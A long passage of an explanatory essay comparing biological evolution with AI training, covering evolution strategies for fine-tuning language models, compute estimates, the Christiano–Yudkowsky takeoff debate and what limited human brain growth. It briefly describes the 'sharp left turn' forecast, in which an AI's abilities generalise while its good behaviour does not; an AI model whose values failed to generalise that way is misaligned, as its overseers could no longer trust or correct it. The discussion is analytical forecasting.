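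Frank calls his law "simply a notational partition of change", so it holds for any learning process, however well the process works. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that it classifies the parts of an algorithm but doesn't specify what kind of population would carry the algorithm out. He also objects that the acceptance rule of Whitelam and colleagues comes from the physics of heat and not from population genetics. Grimmer starts from populations and concludes that ordinary gradient descent, with a particular kind of added noise, faithfully simulates Darwinian evolution. His result covers only asexual organisms whose genotypes vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to apes.

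These results show that selection and gradient descent do not differ in kind as ways of climbing a slope, but they leave out most of what a forecaster would want to know. The equations don't include how much work it takes to find the slope, or how long a step takes, which is 25 years for humans and perhaps a few seconds for a large model. The loss is given in the equations, whereas an animal's fitness changes whenever its rivals improve. The equations also don't capture the difference between a network's parameters, which are the finished circuit, and genes, which are more like instructions for growing a brain that then has to learn.

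### Small populations and large models

Many researchers expected population methods to fail badly on modern AI models because noise would overwhelm random search as the number of parameters grew. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) noted that the method they used resembles testing the slope in random directions, which should scale poorly. But they also noted that the number of parameters can greatly overstate how many directions matter. For example, feeding a simple model every input twice doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder.

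The method, called evolution strategies, makes *N* copies of a model and adds different random noise to each one. It scores the copies and changes the original by

Δ*θ* = (*α*/*N*) × Σ *Z*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

where *ε*ᵢ is the noise in copy *i*, *Z*ᵢ is how far that copy scored above or below the average, in standard deviations, and *α* is a step size. The model therefore moves towards the noise in the better copies and away from the noise in the worse ones. Earlier researchers had typically used populations in the thousands, on networks with a few million parameters at most.

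Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and needed a population of only 30. Fine-tuning means further training a model that can already do a lot. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 31.2 to 66.8 percent correct. The best result from reinforcement learning, the usual method, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, was 55.1 percent. Evolution strategies did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though Qiu and colleagues kept the same settings for evolution strategies throughout and tuned those for reinforcement learning on each model. Countdown is one narrow puzzle, but Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025),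 in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, also found that a version of the method could compete with reinforcement learning on mathematical problems.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why 30 copies can be enough to search billions of dimensions. It shows that the method can work even when every copy is worse than the original. Suppose the original scores 80 percent and two noisy copies score 70 and 74. The model moves towards the noise that produced the 74 and away from the noise that produced the 70. With the settings used in the paper, this move is about 11 times shorter than the noise added to each copy, so it mostly avoids the damage that the noise does. Smaller amounts of noise produced more copies that beat the original, but training was slower because the differences between scores became too small to measure reliably.

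Most of each step is still useless. For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, Dailey and colleagues calculate that the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. Apparently language models can tolerate this, and the total improvement stops growing once the population is large enough to keep the damage small. Other results suggest that the number of copies needed depends on the model and on details of the method. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a model with half a billion parameters got worse later in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or more. For models three and six times as large, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) made progress with only two copies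 after they stopped rescaling the scores. *Hyper-ES* (2026), however, warns that this much irrelevant movement can make training unstable.

A large number of parameters therefore doesn't by itself prevent a population search from working. But all of these language models had already been trained by gradient descent. Dailey and colleagues also trained a network from random parameters with only 16 copies, but it was a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 60,000 parameters. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, a population of two did much worse than larger ones. With 1,048,576 copies, their model reached a lower error than a model of similar dimensions that they trained by backpropagation (roughly 3.40 against 3.58 bits per character of text), but it needed about 180 times as many hours of computing. The comparison also favours evolution strategies,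 because the model trained by backpropagation was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and the team used plain gradient descent rather than the refined versions that developers normally use.

If a capable network has many better versions close by, a capable ape brain may have had them too, and natural selection could have improved it quickly with little information. But selection in these experiments has advantages that natural selection lacked. Dailey and colleagues scored each copy on the same 800 puzzles, so luck mattered much less than it does in an animal's life. The original model also survives when all its variants are worse, whereas a species whose offspring are all worse than their parents is in decline.

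### Which part of AI development stands for evolution

There are at least four answers to this question, and they lead to quite different forecasts.

The first treats training as evolution, with gradient descent as the outer loop. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) illustrates this with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes and rejects a forecast that people draw from this analogy. Selection built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than selection could have added them. The forecast is that gradient descent will likewise build a learning process inside a model, and that this process will add abilities much faster than gradient descent does. This supports the "sharp left turn" that the AI researcher Nate Soares predicts. At that stage, an AI's abilities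 suddenly extend to many new areas, but its good behaviour doesn't.

Language models also have an inner learning process, since they learn from what they read during a task, but its timing is very different. A human brain learns for decades between genetic updates and can build up a great deal that did not come from selection. A model in training is updated after each batch of data, so what it works out during a task has little time to accumulate. An AI agent that worked for months and kept what it learned would fit the analogy better than a model in training.

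Byrnes prefers to compare training with a single human life. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sets out the correspondence as follows.

| Human intelligence | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| The genome | All the code for training and running a Pac-Man program |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the program |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |
| Evolution | Perhaps an automated search over a few settings that people can understand |

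The last row is the most important because programmers write the equivalent of the genome, which leaves only a small role for evolution. Byrnes points out that evolution judges variants purely by trying them out, without any understanding, so it works only where an extraordinary amount of trial and error is possible. People can also reject an idea because it makes no sense, so the time evolution took is weak evidence of how long programmers will take.

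Under this mapping, a leap would come when someone starts a new training run with a better learning algorithm, not from a process that emerges during an existing run. Byrnes thinks such a change could be fast but would probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. The mapping also fits the sizes involved. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the part of the human genome where changes do harm comes to about 49 megabytes. That is far too little to list the strengths of the connections in a brain, but a reasonable size for a program that grows a brain and sets it learning. The mapping fits less well at birth, because training usually starts from random parameters, while a newborn animal's brain already has some structure.

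A third mapping puts the whole research community in evolution's place. Laboratories try out many designs, keep those that perform well and build on them, and each training run counts as one life. This search is wider than the one in Byrnes's last row because it includes everything that researchers do by hand. It also has advantages over natural selection, since researchers can choose a design for the sake of a later step, combine ideas from unrelated projects, and adopt a rival's improvement within months instead of waiting for it to spread through descent. In this mapping, the speed of progress depends on the speed of research. If AI systems take over the research, the search will have produced something that speeds up the search, which is the loop that Good described. The other two mappings don't contain that loop by themselves.

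Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed a fourth view on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in October 2025. He said that AI developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because their models come from imitating text that people wrote and not from evolution. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, which is too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of that ability. Developers can't re-run evolution, so they use pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Karpathy called it "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

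The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that evolution and pretraining supply different things. The genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution mainly gave humans a way of acquiring it, whereas pretraining fills a model with knowledge directly. Patel thought the comparison would hold only if pretraining also teaches a model how to learn. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, and suggested that models might even be better off with less of the knowledge. Research on evolution strategies partly supports him. Small populations were enough to improve large language models after pretraining, while the model that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch did much better with large populations than with a population of two. This suggests that pretraining creates a good starting point for further search, but not that the starting point is good for the same reasons as a newborn's brain.

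Karpathy considers the timetable of human evolution almost useless as a guide to AI, because the models took a different route and start with skills that humans acquired last, such as writing. He expected progress to be gradual, with about a decade of work left before AI agents could do a human employee's job.

### What the computing figures show

One way to test these comparisons is to count operations. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* how much computing it would take to repeat the evolution of human intelligence. Most animals with neurons have been tiny, so she assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with a nervous system worth about 10⁴ operations per second. The first neurons appeared somewhat less than a billion years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying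 the three numbers gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

She used this as a rough upper bound and gave it only a 10 percent weight in her forecast. The figure leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which could be enormous. It also includes the nervous systems of all worms, most of which had nothing to do with the origin of humans. For comparison, she estimated that one human upbringing takes about 10²⁴ operations, assuming a brain performs 10¹⁵ per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

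AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest training runs had been growing by a factor of four or five per year, so at that rate the largest runs of late 2026 would use a few times 10²⁷ operations. Even a run of 10²⁸ would be ten trillion times smaller than Cotra's estimate for evolution, and developers would need another 20 years of growth at the same rate to reach that estimate.

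Yet the models of 2026 can do things that very few humans can. In his early 2025 review, Byrnes noted that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Other abilities lag behind. In November, Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task.

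These results show that developers don't have to repeat evolution, operation for operation, before a machine can do difficult intellectual work. They count against using the first mapping to predict how much computing AI will need, but not against the claim that training can produce a faster learner. The third mapping doesn't have this problem, because researchers don't search blindly and could find in a few thousand runs what selection needed a billion years to find.

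The second mapping comes closer, but a training run of 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ operations still uses as much computation as a thousand to ten thousand human upbringings. Byrnes could say that the code is still much worse at learning than a brain is. Karpathy could say that a child starts with what evolution provided, and that much of the extra computing makes up for the model's lack of it. Both explanations fit the totals. Measuring how much a model still has to learn once it has a newborn's innate skills would help to decide between them, but nobody knows how to give a model those skills directly.

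Human text makes the comparison harder still. A language model learns from the writings of people whose brains evolution had already shaped, so its developers get part of evolution's output without repeating the search that produced it. The figures show that a machine can reach expert level in mathematics with around 10²⁷ operations when it can learn from human work. A search that began without that work could need far more operations, and no experiment so far has come close to measuring how many.

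## What selection favoured before humans, and what AI developers select for

Most of the search that Cotra counted was not a search for intelligence. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it increases fitness. Most living things thrive without a brain, as the anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution*. Brain tissue needs a lot of energy, so a variant that makes an animal a better planner spreads only if the plans bring in enough extra food, safety or mates to make up for that energy. Sometimes the benefits are too small. Naked mole rats, for example, breed more cooperatively than any other mole rat and have the smallest brains for their size. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, suggest that animals can manage with smaller brains when they can rely on the skills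 of others.

This matters for forecasts because a sudden change in what selection favours can look like a sudden change in what is possible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based an influential argument on this point in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano was answering people who expect AI to leap ahead as humans leapt ahead of other apes. He argues that the ancestors of chimpanzees were selected for surviving and breeding as apes, which had little to do with developing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Since selection had hardly worked on these abilities, simple changes could have improved them a great deal. Similarly, a factory that has never tried to make its machines quieter can probably do so easily, even if it can barely make them any faster after decades of trying.

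At some point the way of life of human ancestors changed and these abilities became advantageous. Selection then improved them steadily, and the improvement looks like a leap only in comparison with the long period when they hardly mattered. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness from the beginning. If a simple change makes an AI much more useful, they should find it early, while the rest of the system is still weak. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise without a jump like the one between apes and humans.

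Christiano attributes the earlier neglect of these abilities partly to selection's lack of foresight. He adds that selection acts mostly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. For example, an ape gains little from teaching its neighbours.

Continuous progress can still be very fast. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and in 2021 he put the usual rate at 3 or 4 percent. He expects a slow takeoff but, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

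Christiano also argued that the human case can teach only a limited amount about intelligence. Let *s* be the probability, judged before looking at the human record, that selection had neglected the abilities that make humans powerful. If it had, people should expect a leap even if intelligence improves smoothly whenever someone works on it. The smooth view therefore gives the leap a probability of at least about *s*, and the view that intelligence naturally comes in jumps gives it at most 1. By Bayes's theorem,

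odds of the "jumps" view afterwards ≤ odds beforehand / *s*

Someone who starts at even odds and sets *s* at 0.5 can end no higher than 2 to 1, or 67 percent. With *s* at 0.1, the limit is 10 to 1, or 91 percent. Christiano's argument therefore works only if *s* is fairly high, and research on why human brains grew gives some idea of whether it is.

### Why human brains grew

Biologists have proposed three main kinds of explanation for larger brains. According to ecological hypotheses, larger brains helped animals find and process food. According to social hypotheses, they helped animals cooperate and compete with each other, which could start an arms race in which each individual needs to be cleverer because the others are. According to cultural hypotheses, they helped animals learn from others, which is more useful when others know more.

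The usual test is to compare species and see what correlates with a large brain. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found a consistent link with diet in primates and some evidence for a link with social life. In carnivores, they found that ecological factors such as home range size were the best predictors. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) reports that primates which travel further each day, a sign of difficult foraging, have larger brains. Population density, a proxy for social demands, predicted whole-brain size less well than travel did, but it predicted the size of the frontal pole, a region at the very front, about as well. An earlier review of the human case, in *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), instead called the support for ecological explanations relatively weak.

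Comparisons like these are poor evidence of causes. A species may have evolved a large brain because it lived in large groups, or it may be able to live in large groups because it has a large brain. Group size results from many inherited tendencies, such as tolerance and aggression, and is not itself an inherited trait, as *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* notes. Large groups also bring more competition for food, so the social and ecological explanations overlap.

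González-Forero and Gardner tried to avoid the problem by simulating evolution under conditions they could control. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses a lot of energy, at a rate estimated from real humans, but it lets her learn skills that bring in energy. She uses these skills to get food alone or with a partner, to compete against one other female, or to join a partner in competing against another pair. The researchers varied the mix of these challenges and looked for the mix that produced adult brains and bodies of human size.

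The best mix of challenges was 60 percent getting food alone, 30 percent getting it with a partner and 10 percent competition between pairs, with no one-to-one competition. It produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms, against an observed average of 1.31 for women. The percentages are shares of the challenges an individual faces and don't measure how much each one contributed to brain growth. In the model, only the challenge of getting food alone enlarged the brain. Cooperation made it smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills. One-to-one competition either produced brains too large on bodies too small, or made food so hard to win that females stopped putting energy into growth and bred early.

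In González-Forero and Gardner's model, difficult foraging led to human-sized brains only when a female who already had many skills still gained a good deal from learning another. They suggest that culture might explain this, since a young person surrounded by accumulated knowledge has more left to learn. McElreath replies that the connection is speculative because the model contains no cultural dynamics, and that some of its results are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into offspring.

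A later version of the model produced a stranger result. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the simulated population through evolutionary time and separated what selection acted on directly from what merely changed along with it. In simplified form, the change in brain size at each step is

Δ(brain size) = *ι* × Σ *L*ⱼ *S*ⱼ

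Here *S*ⱼ is how much having more ovarian follicles at age *j* raises fitness, *L*ⱼ is how closely inherited changes in brain size go together with changes in follicle number at that age, and *ι* is the supply of new mutations. The equation has no term for a direct benefit of a larger brain. On this account, the human brain still grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms as a by-product of selection for fertility, because the mutations that enlarged it also tended to give females more follicles later in life.

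Calling the large human brain a "by-product" is a weaker claim than it sounds. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) acknowledges that the result follows from its assumptions. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on ovarian follicles, so selection could not act directly on anything else. A larger brain could still help indirectly by bringing in energy, and its total effect on fitness was mostly positive early in the simulation and slightly negative by the end. The simulated history also only partly matches the fossil record. *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size within about 1.1 million years of the start of the genus *Homo*, more than a million years too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it stabilises. González-Forero claims only to have shown why the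 human brain could have evolved.

These explanations have different consequences for Christiano's premise. If social rivalry drove brain growth, selection had probably been favouring general cleverness in group-living primates, including the ancestors of chimpanzees, for a long time, which makes it harder to say that there had been little selection for it. The ecological model supports his premise better, since brains grew only after the challenges and the benefits of learning had changed. The cultural explanation also fits a late change in what selection favoured, but it leaves open why learning became useful so late. If culture is useful only to an animal that is already very intelligent, the leap reflects a real threshold and not just a lack of earlier selection for intelligence.

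If the brain grew as a by-product, evolution selected for intelligence even less than Christiano supposed. But that would weaken his account of the next stage, in which selection improved the new abilities because they increased fitness. Human intelligence would also be an example of a search process producing a powerful ability while selecting for something else, which could happen in AI training too. Overall, the biological evidence makes a fairly high value of *s* reasonable, but nearly all of it concerns the size of brains, with little on how they learn.

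### Whether developers would find every simple improvement

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and reduced it to two claims. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue all the simple, powerful changes to their AI systems. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the argument covered a small part of what matters.

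Ngo thinks chimpanzees already have good general and social skills, such as memory and reading each other's emotions, but seriously lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations for this gap.

| Why other animals lack cultural skills | Ngo's probability that it is the main reason | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | A jump is more likely |
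| The skills would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them | 45% | Christiano's argument holds |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social skills | 15% | A jump is more likely |

Simple arithmetic supports the idea that culture suddenly becomes useful. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) learners on average. Raising *p* from 90 to 95 percent doubles that from 10 to 20, so a small gain in copying ability lets a group keep much more. But easy skills can survive poor copying, so a species could begin with those and add harder ones gradually, which would make the change less sudden.

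The explanation that favours Christiano's argument also has some support. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains little. The listener also has to trust the speaker, and the speaker has to get something in return. But Ngo points out that other kinds of altruism have overcome the same obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. He finds it hard to see why culture didn't overcome them too, if it would have been even more useful.

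In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that simple changes to an ape must have been possible, because otherwise humans would hardly have evolved. Ngo explained that by "simple" he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations. This is quite a demanding condition, because by the earlier estimates for a population of a million, that is long enough for only about two mutations that depend on each other, though many existing variants could spread side by side.

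Ngo's doubts about developers start from the history of their field. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple networks, in 1969. If researchers overlook a good idea for years while computers improve, finding it late could have a much larger effect than finding it early. Progress stays smooth if more computing power can substitute for the missing idea. But Ngo suspected that AI was moving towards ideas being worth more on larger computers, in which case a late discovery brings a bigger jump.

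He also doubted that developers can select for usefulness itself. They have to train on something they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that useful abilities follow. Christiano had accepted that abilities can appear abruptly within a single training run for this reason, but he denied that the same happens across the field.

Shah thought Ngo had misidentified the difference between evolution and AI developers. In his view, the important difference is what each process selects for, regardless of how skilfully it searches. Even if developers searched as blindly as evolution, he would still expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging their systems on usefulness. He compared evolution to a student who studies physics for years and then learns abstract algebra quickly. The student's algebra improves suddenly only because the student had not been trying to learn it before.

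One of Ngo's thought experiments illustrates his disagreement with Shah. In it, breeders select monkeys over many generations for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to improve much more steadily than human ancestors did if the breeders rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting another jump. Shah's answer is more convincing for abilities that breeders can recognise in a weak form. It does not help with abilities that show no measurable benefit until several parts are in place, or that nobody thinks to test.

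### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the subject in a written exchange. Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had not selected for usefulness, and that progress might therefore look different when people do, but he thought the human case was still informative. Human ancestors needed brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and much the same brains could later build nuclear power plants. Selection changes a species by adding a fairly small number of genes. He argued that there must therefore be fairly small changes to an ape-like mind that open up many new fields at once, whatever selection favoured at the time.

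This is a strong reply to the view that a change in selection explains away the leap. It shows that such changes exist, but not when developers would find them. If developers find one while their systems are still much weaker than an ape in other ways, they could end up with a broad but mediocre AI that improves over years. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" of the moment when general ability first appears. He added that developers could then give the system a hundred times more computing power, and Christiano's argument doesn't guarantee that this step would take years.

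Differences between people raise a similar difficulty for Christiano. Although John von Neumann's brain was roughly ordinary in size, he was far better at mathematics than almost anyone else. Christiano has conceded that his argument is a bit weaker in this case, because selection on humans comes closer to favouring technical ability than selection on chimpanzees did.

Yudkowsky also attacked the assumption that smooth progress is normal. The Wright Flyer did not follow an earlier aeroplane that flew 80 percent slower, he said, and no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year before it. He thought that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often deserve a low probability *s*. Christiano answered that jumps come mostly where few people have been working. He said the Go program AlphaGo beat earlier trends when a large laboratory entered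 a field that individual programmers had led. Once an industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars, he argued, the easy gains are gone and it is hard for anyone to get far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that an important invention often comes from a neglected corner of a well-funded field.

The two also disagreed about what happens when a faster process overtakes a slower one. Christiano pointed out that cultural change overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, without having to be infinitely fast, and he expected AI to overtake human researchers in the same way. Yudkowsky thought the question of when human intelligence was exactly as fast as evolution had no clear meaning.

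### Christiano's forecast and what has happened since

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field, pass the human level there and keep improving. He expected coding assistants to start out bad, improve slightly, and then greatly speed up programming well before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky made fewer testable predictions. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding tools stagnated for five years, or if they leapt ahead in two.

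Christiano was right that AI would be worth a lot of money before it matched people in every area. In November 2026, models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, but the industry built on them was already very large. Xinhua reported that month that the chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres. Ngo had suggested that useful AI could be expected this early because people can fill the gaps in its abilities, whereas a wild animal has to manage everything itself.

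Christiano was less accurate about the pace. He guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have made it at most about $160 million by 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that income from its coding tool Claude Code had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after general release. Yudkowsky had named coding as one area where he would bet on a jump in income, because it is barely regulated. Christiano also expected competition to erode Nvidia's high markup, but more than half of Nvidia's revenue that quarter was profit. His test based on world output is unresolved, since output has not doubled within either four years or one.

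The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is a more direct measure of ability. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This was above the earlier trend, but a five-point gain is only about four months of progress at the old rate and does not resemble the gap between apes and humans. OpenAI's next model roughly tied the new record within days, much as Christiano would expect in a crowded field.

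A smooth index of benchmark scores is still weak evidence against a later jump, because combining many tests hides sudden changes in any one of them. In a simple average of 40 tests, a rise from 10 to 90 percent on one test adds only two points. Benchmarks also cover abilities that people already know how to test, while Yudkowsky expected that a decisive new method might begin with no great advantage on existing tasks and improve much faster on others. Similarly, Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew gradually within each human species, so a chart of brain volume would not have shown that farming or science was coming.

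A gradual change can also have an abrupt effect when a process's output feeds back into it. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds. If each produces 1.001, the number grows by about the same factor. A chart of the multiplication factor would show a change of only 0.2 percent. Christiano replies that an AI able to improve itself greatly in a day would follow one that needed a month, so people would see research speeding up first. A benchmark index can't settle this, because it measures what models can do, not how much they contribute to building the next ones.

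## What kept the human brain from growing further

After tripling in volume, human brains stopped growing and may have shrunk. If the constraints of having a body stopped the growth, machines need not stop at the same point. Biologists have measured most of these constraints but still disagree about which mattered most.

### Energy and neurons

The adult brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*. That is around 20 watts, or a little over 400 kilocalories a day. Nerve cells use much of this energy to pump ions across their membranes so that they can fire again.

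The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that a brain's energy use is roughly proportional to its number of neurons. Her laboratory counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and sampling it. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in animals from mice to humans. At that rate, a human brain, with 86 billion neurons by her count, needs about 516 kilocalories a day, and a chimpanzee's, with an estimated 28 billion, needs about 170.

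Herculano-Houzel's counts also suggest how primates could fit so many neurons in their brains. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times larger, because the neurons also get bigger, while a primate brain is only 10 or 11 times larger. A rodent brain that weighed as much as a human brain would hold about 12 billion neurons. On this account, the human brain is a scaled-up version of an ordinary primate brain.

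The estimate of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it comes from four men's brains and that the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. The lightest of those brains had more neurons (72 billion) than the heaviest (63 billion). *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* adds that neuron counts predict animals' cognitive performance too loosely to infer a species' behaviour from them. The threefold gap between humans and chimpanzees is large enough to be meaningful despite these problems, but small differences between human species are not.

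In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain how human ancestors got the energy for extra neurons. Because humans' resting energy use is not unusually high for their weight, Aiello and Wheeler argued that a better diet had allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for the brain. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) tested this in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* by comparing organ masses in 100 mammal species. They found that larger brains usually came with smaller fat reserves rather than smaller guts, as Potts (2011) notes in *Big brains explained*. Aiello welcomed the data in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* and suggested that smaller guts, more body fat and a different way of moving may all have contributed.

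Trade-offs between the brain and other organs occur in some animals. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) studied guppies from lines bred for large or small brains, and the large-brained lines had smaller guts. The evidence from people is weak. In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) scanned 70 women and estimated that investment in the brain reduces investment in muscle and other organs, but their margin of error includes no effect.

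Human ancestors also increased their total energy use. Researchers can measure an animal's daily energy use by giving it water containing rare isotopes and tracking how fast the isotopes leave its body. By this measure, humans use more energy for their size than any other great ape, according to *The Homo erectus Female Revisited*.

Cooking may have supplied some of the extra energy. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argued that the hours available for eating limit how much energy apes can get from raw food. Herculano-Houzel estimates that humans have 60 billion more neurons than an orangutan-sized ancestor, and that these need an extra 360 kilocalories a day. Karin Isler, one of Navarrete's co-authors, objected in National Geographic that the argument rests mainly on the gorilla, which feeds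 slowly because it eats a lot of leaves. Meat and fat might have provided the energy without cooking.

### How a trade-off stops growth

An energy cost can stop a brain from growing without any fixed barrier. Suppose an animal has 100 units of energy a day. It spends *B* on its brain and the remainder, *R*, on growth, defence and breeding, and its fitness is

fitness = *B*^0.2 × *R*^0.8

| Energy for the brain | Gain in fitness from one more unit there | Loss from one unit less elsewhere | Fitness (best = 100) |
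|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 95.7 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 30 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 97.5 |

Brain size settles at 20 units of energy, where one more unit adds as much fitness in the brain as in the rest of the body. The animal would still think better with 30 units but would leave 2.5 percent fewer offspring.

The best brain size depends on how much food the animal finds and how useful thinking is. If the animal finds 150 units of food a day instead of 100, the best brain uses 30 of them. If thinking instead becomes more useful, so that the exponents are 0.3 and 0.7, the best brain uses 30 of the original 100 units. Nobody knows the real exponents, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that if intelligence is useful to nearly every primate, most differences in relative brain size may reflect how well each species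 avoids the drawbacks of a large brain.

### Birth and childhood

Upright walking is thought to favour a narrow pelvis, while a baby with a large head needs a wide one. Anthropologists call this conflict the obstetrical dilemma. According to *Take it to the limit*, human babies weigh about twice as much as newborn great apes but are born with at most 30 percent of their adult brain mass, compared with 40 to 65 percent in the apes. Human pregnancy is about as long as expected for a primate of human size. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* therefore rejects the popular claim that human mothers give birth early so that the head will fit, though it defends the dilemma itself.

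In a rival account from 2012, the limit is again energy, and pregnancy ends when the mother's energy use approaches the most she can sustain. *Squatting, pelvic morphology and a reconsideration of childbirth difficulties* reports two findings that weaken the case that the pelvis is the limit: an experiment in which women's wider hips did not make them walk or run less efficiently, and evidence that other species also have a tight fit at birth. The two accounts are compatible, and *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* accepts both limits.

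Either limit restricts the brain at birth much more than the adult brain, since most human brain growth happens after birth. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the human brain's size mainly to fast fetal growth that continues into infancy, a pattern that followed changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. This supports Worden's view that evolving a larger brain needed little new genetic information, in which case the difficulty lay in supporting it.

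A larger brain can also take longer to mature, which leaves a mother time for fewer children. Ape mothers get no help and can raise a child only every five to eight years, Isler says in Medical Xpress' *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain* (2011). A mother with 24 fertile years has time for four children at six-year intervals but only three at eight-year intervals. If a larger brain took two more years to mature, each child would therefore have to be a third more likely to survive and breed to make up for the lost birth. Isler thinks shared child care let humans have both large brains and more frequent births.

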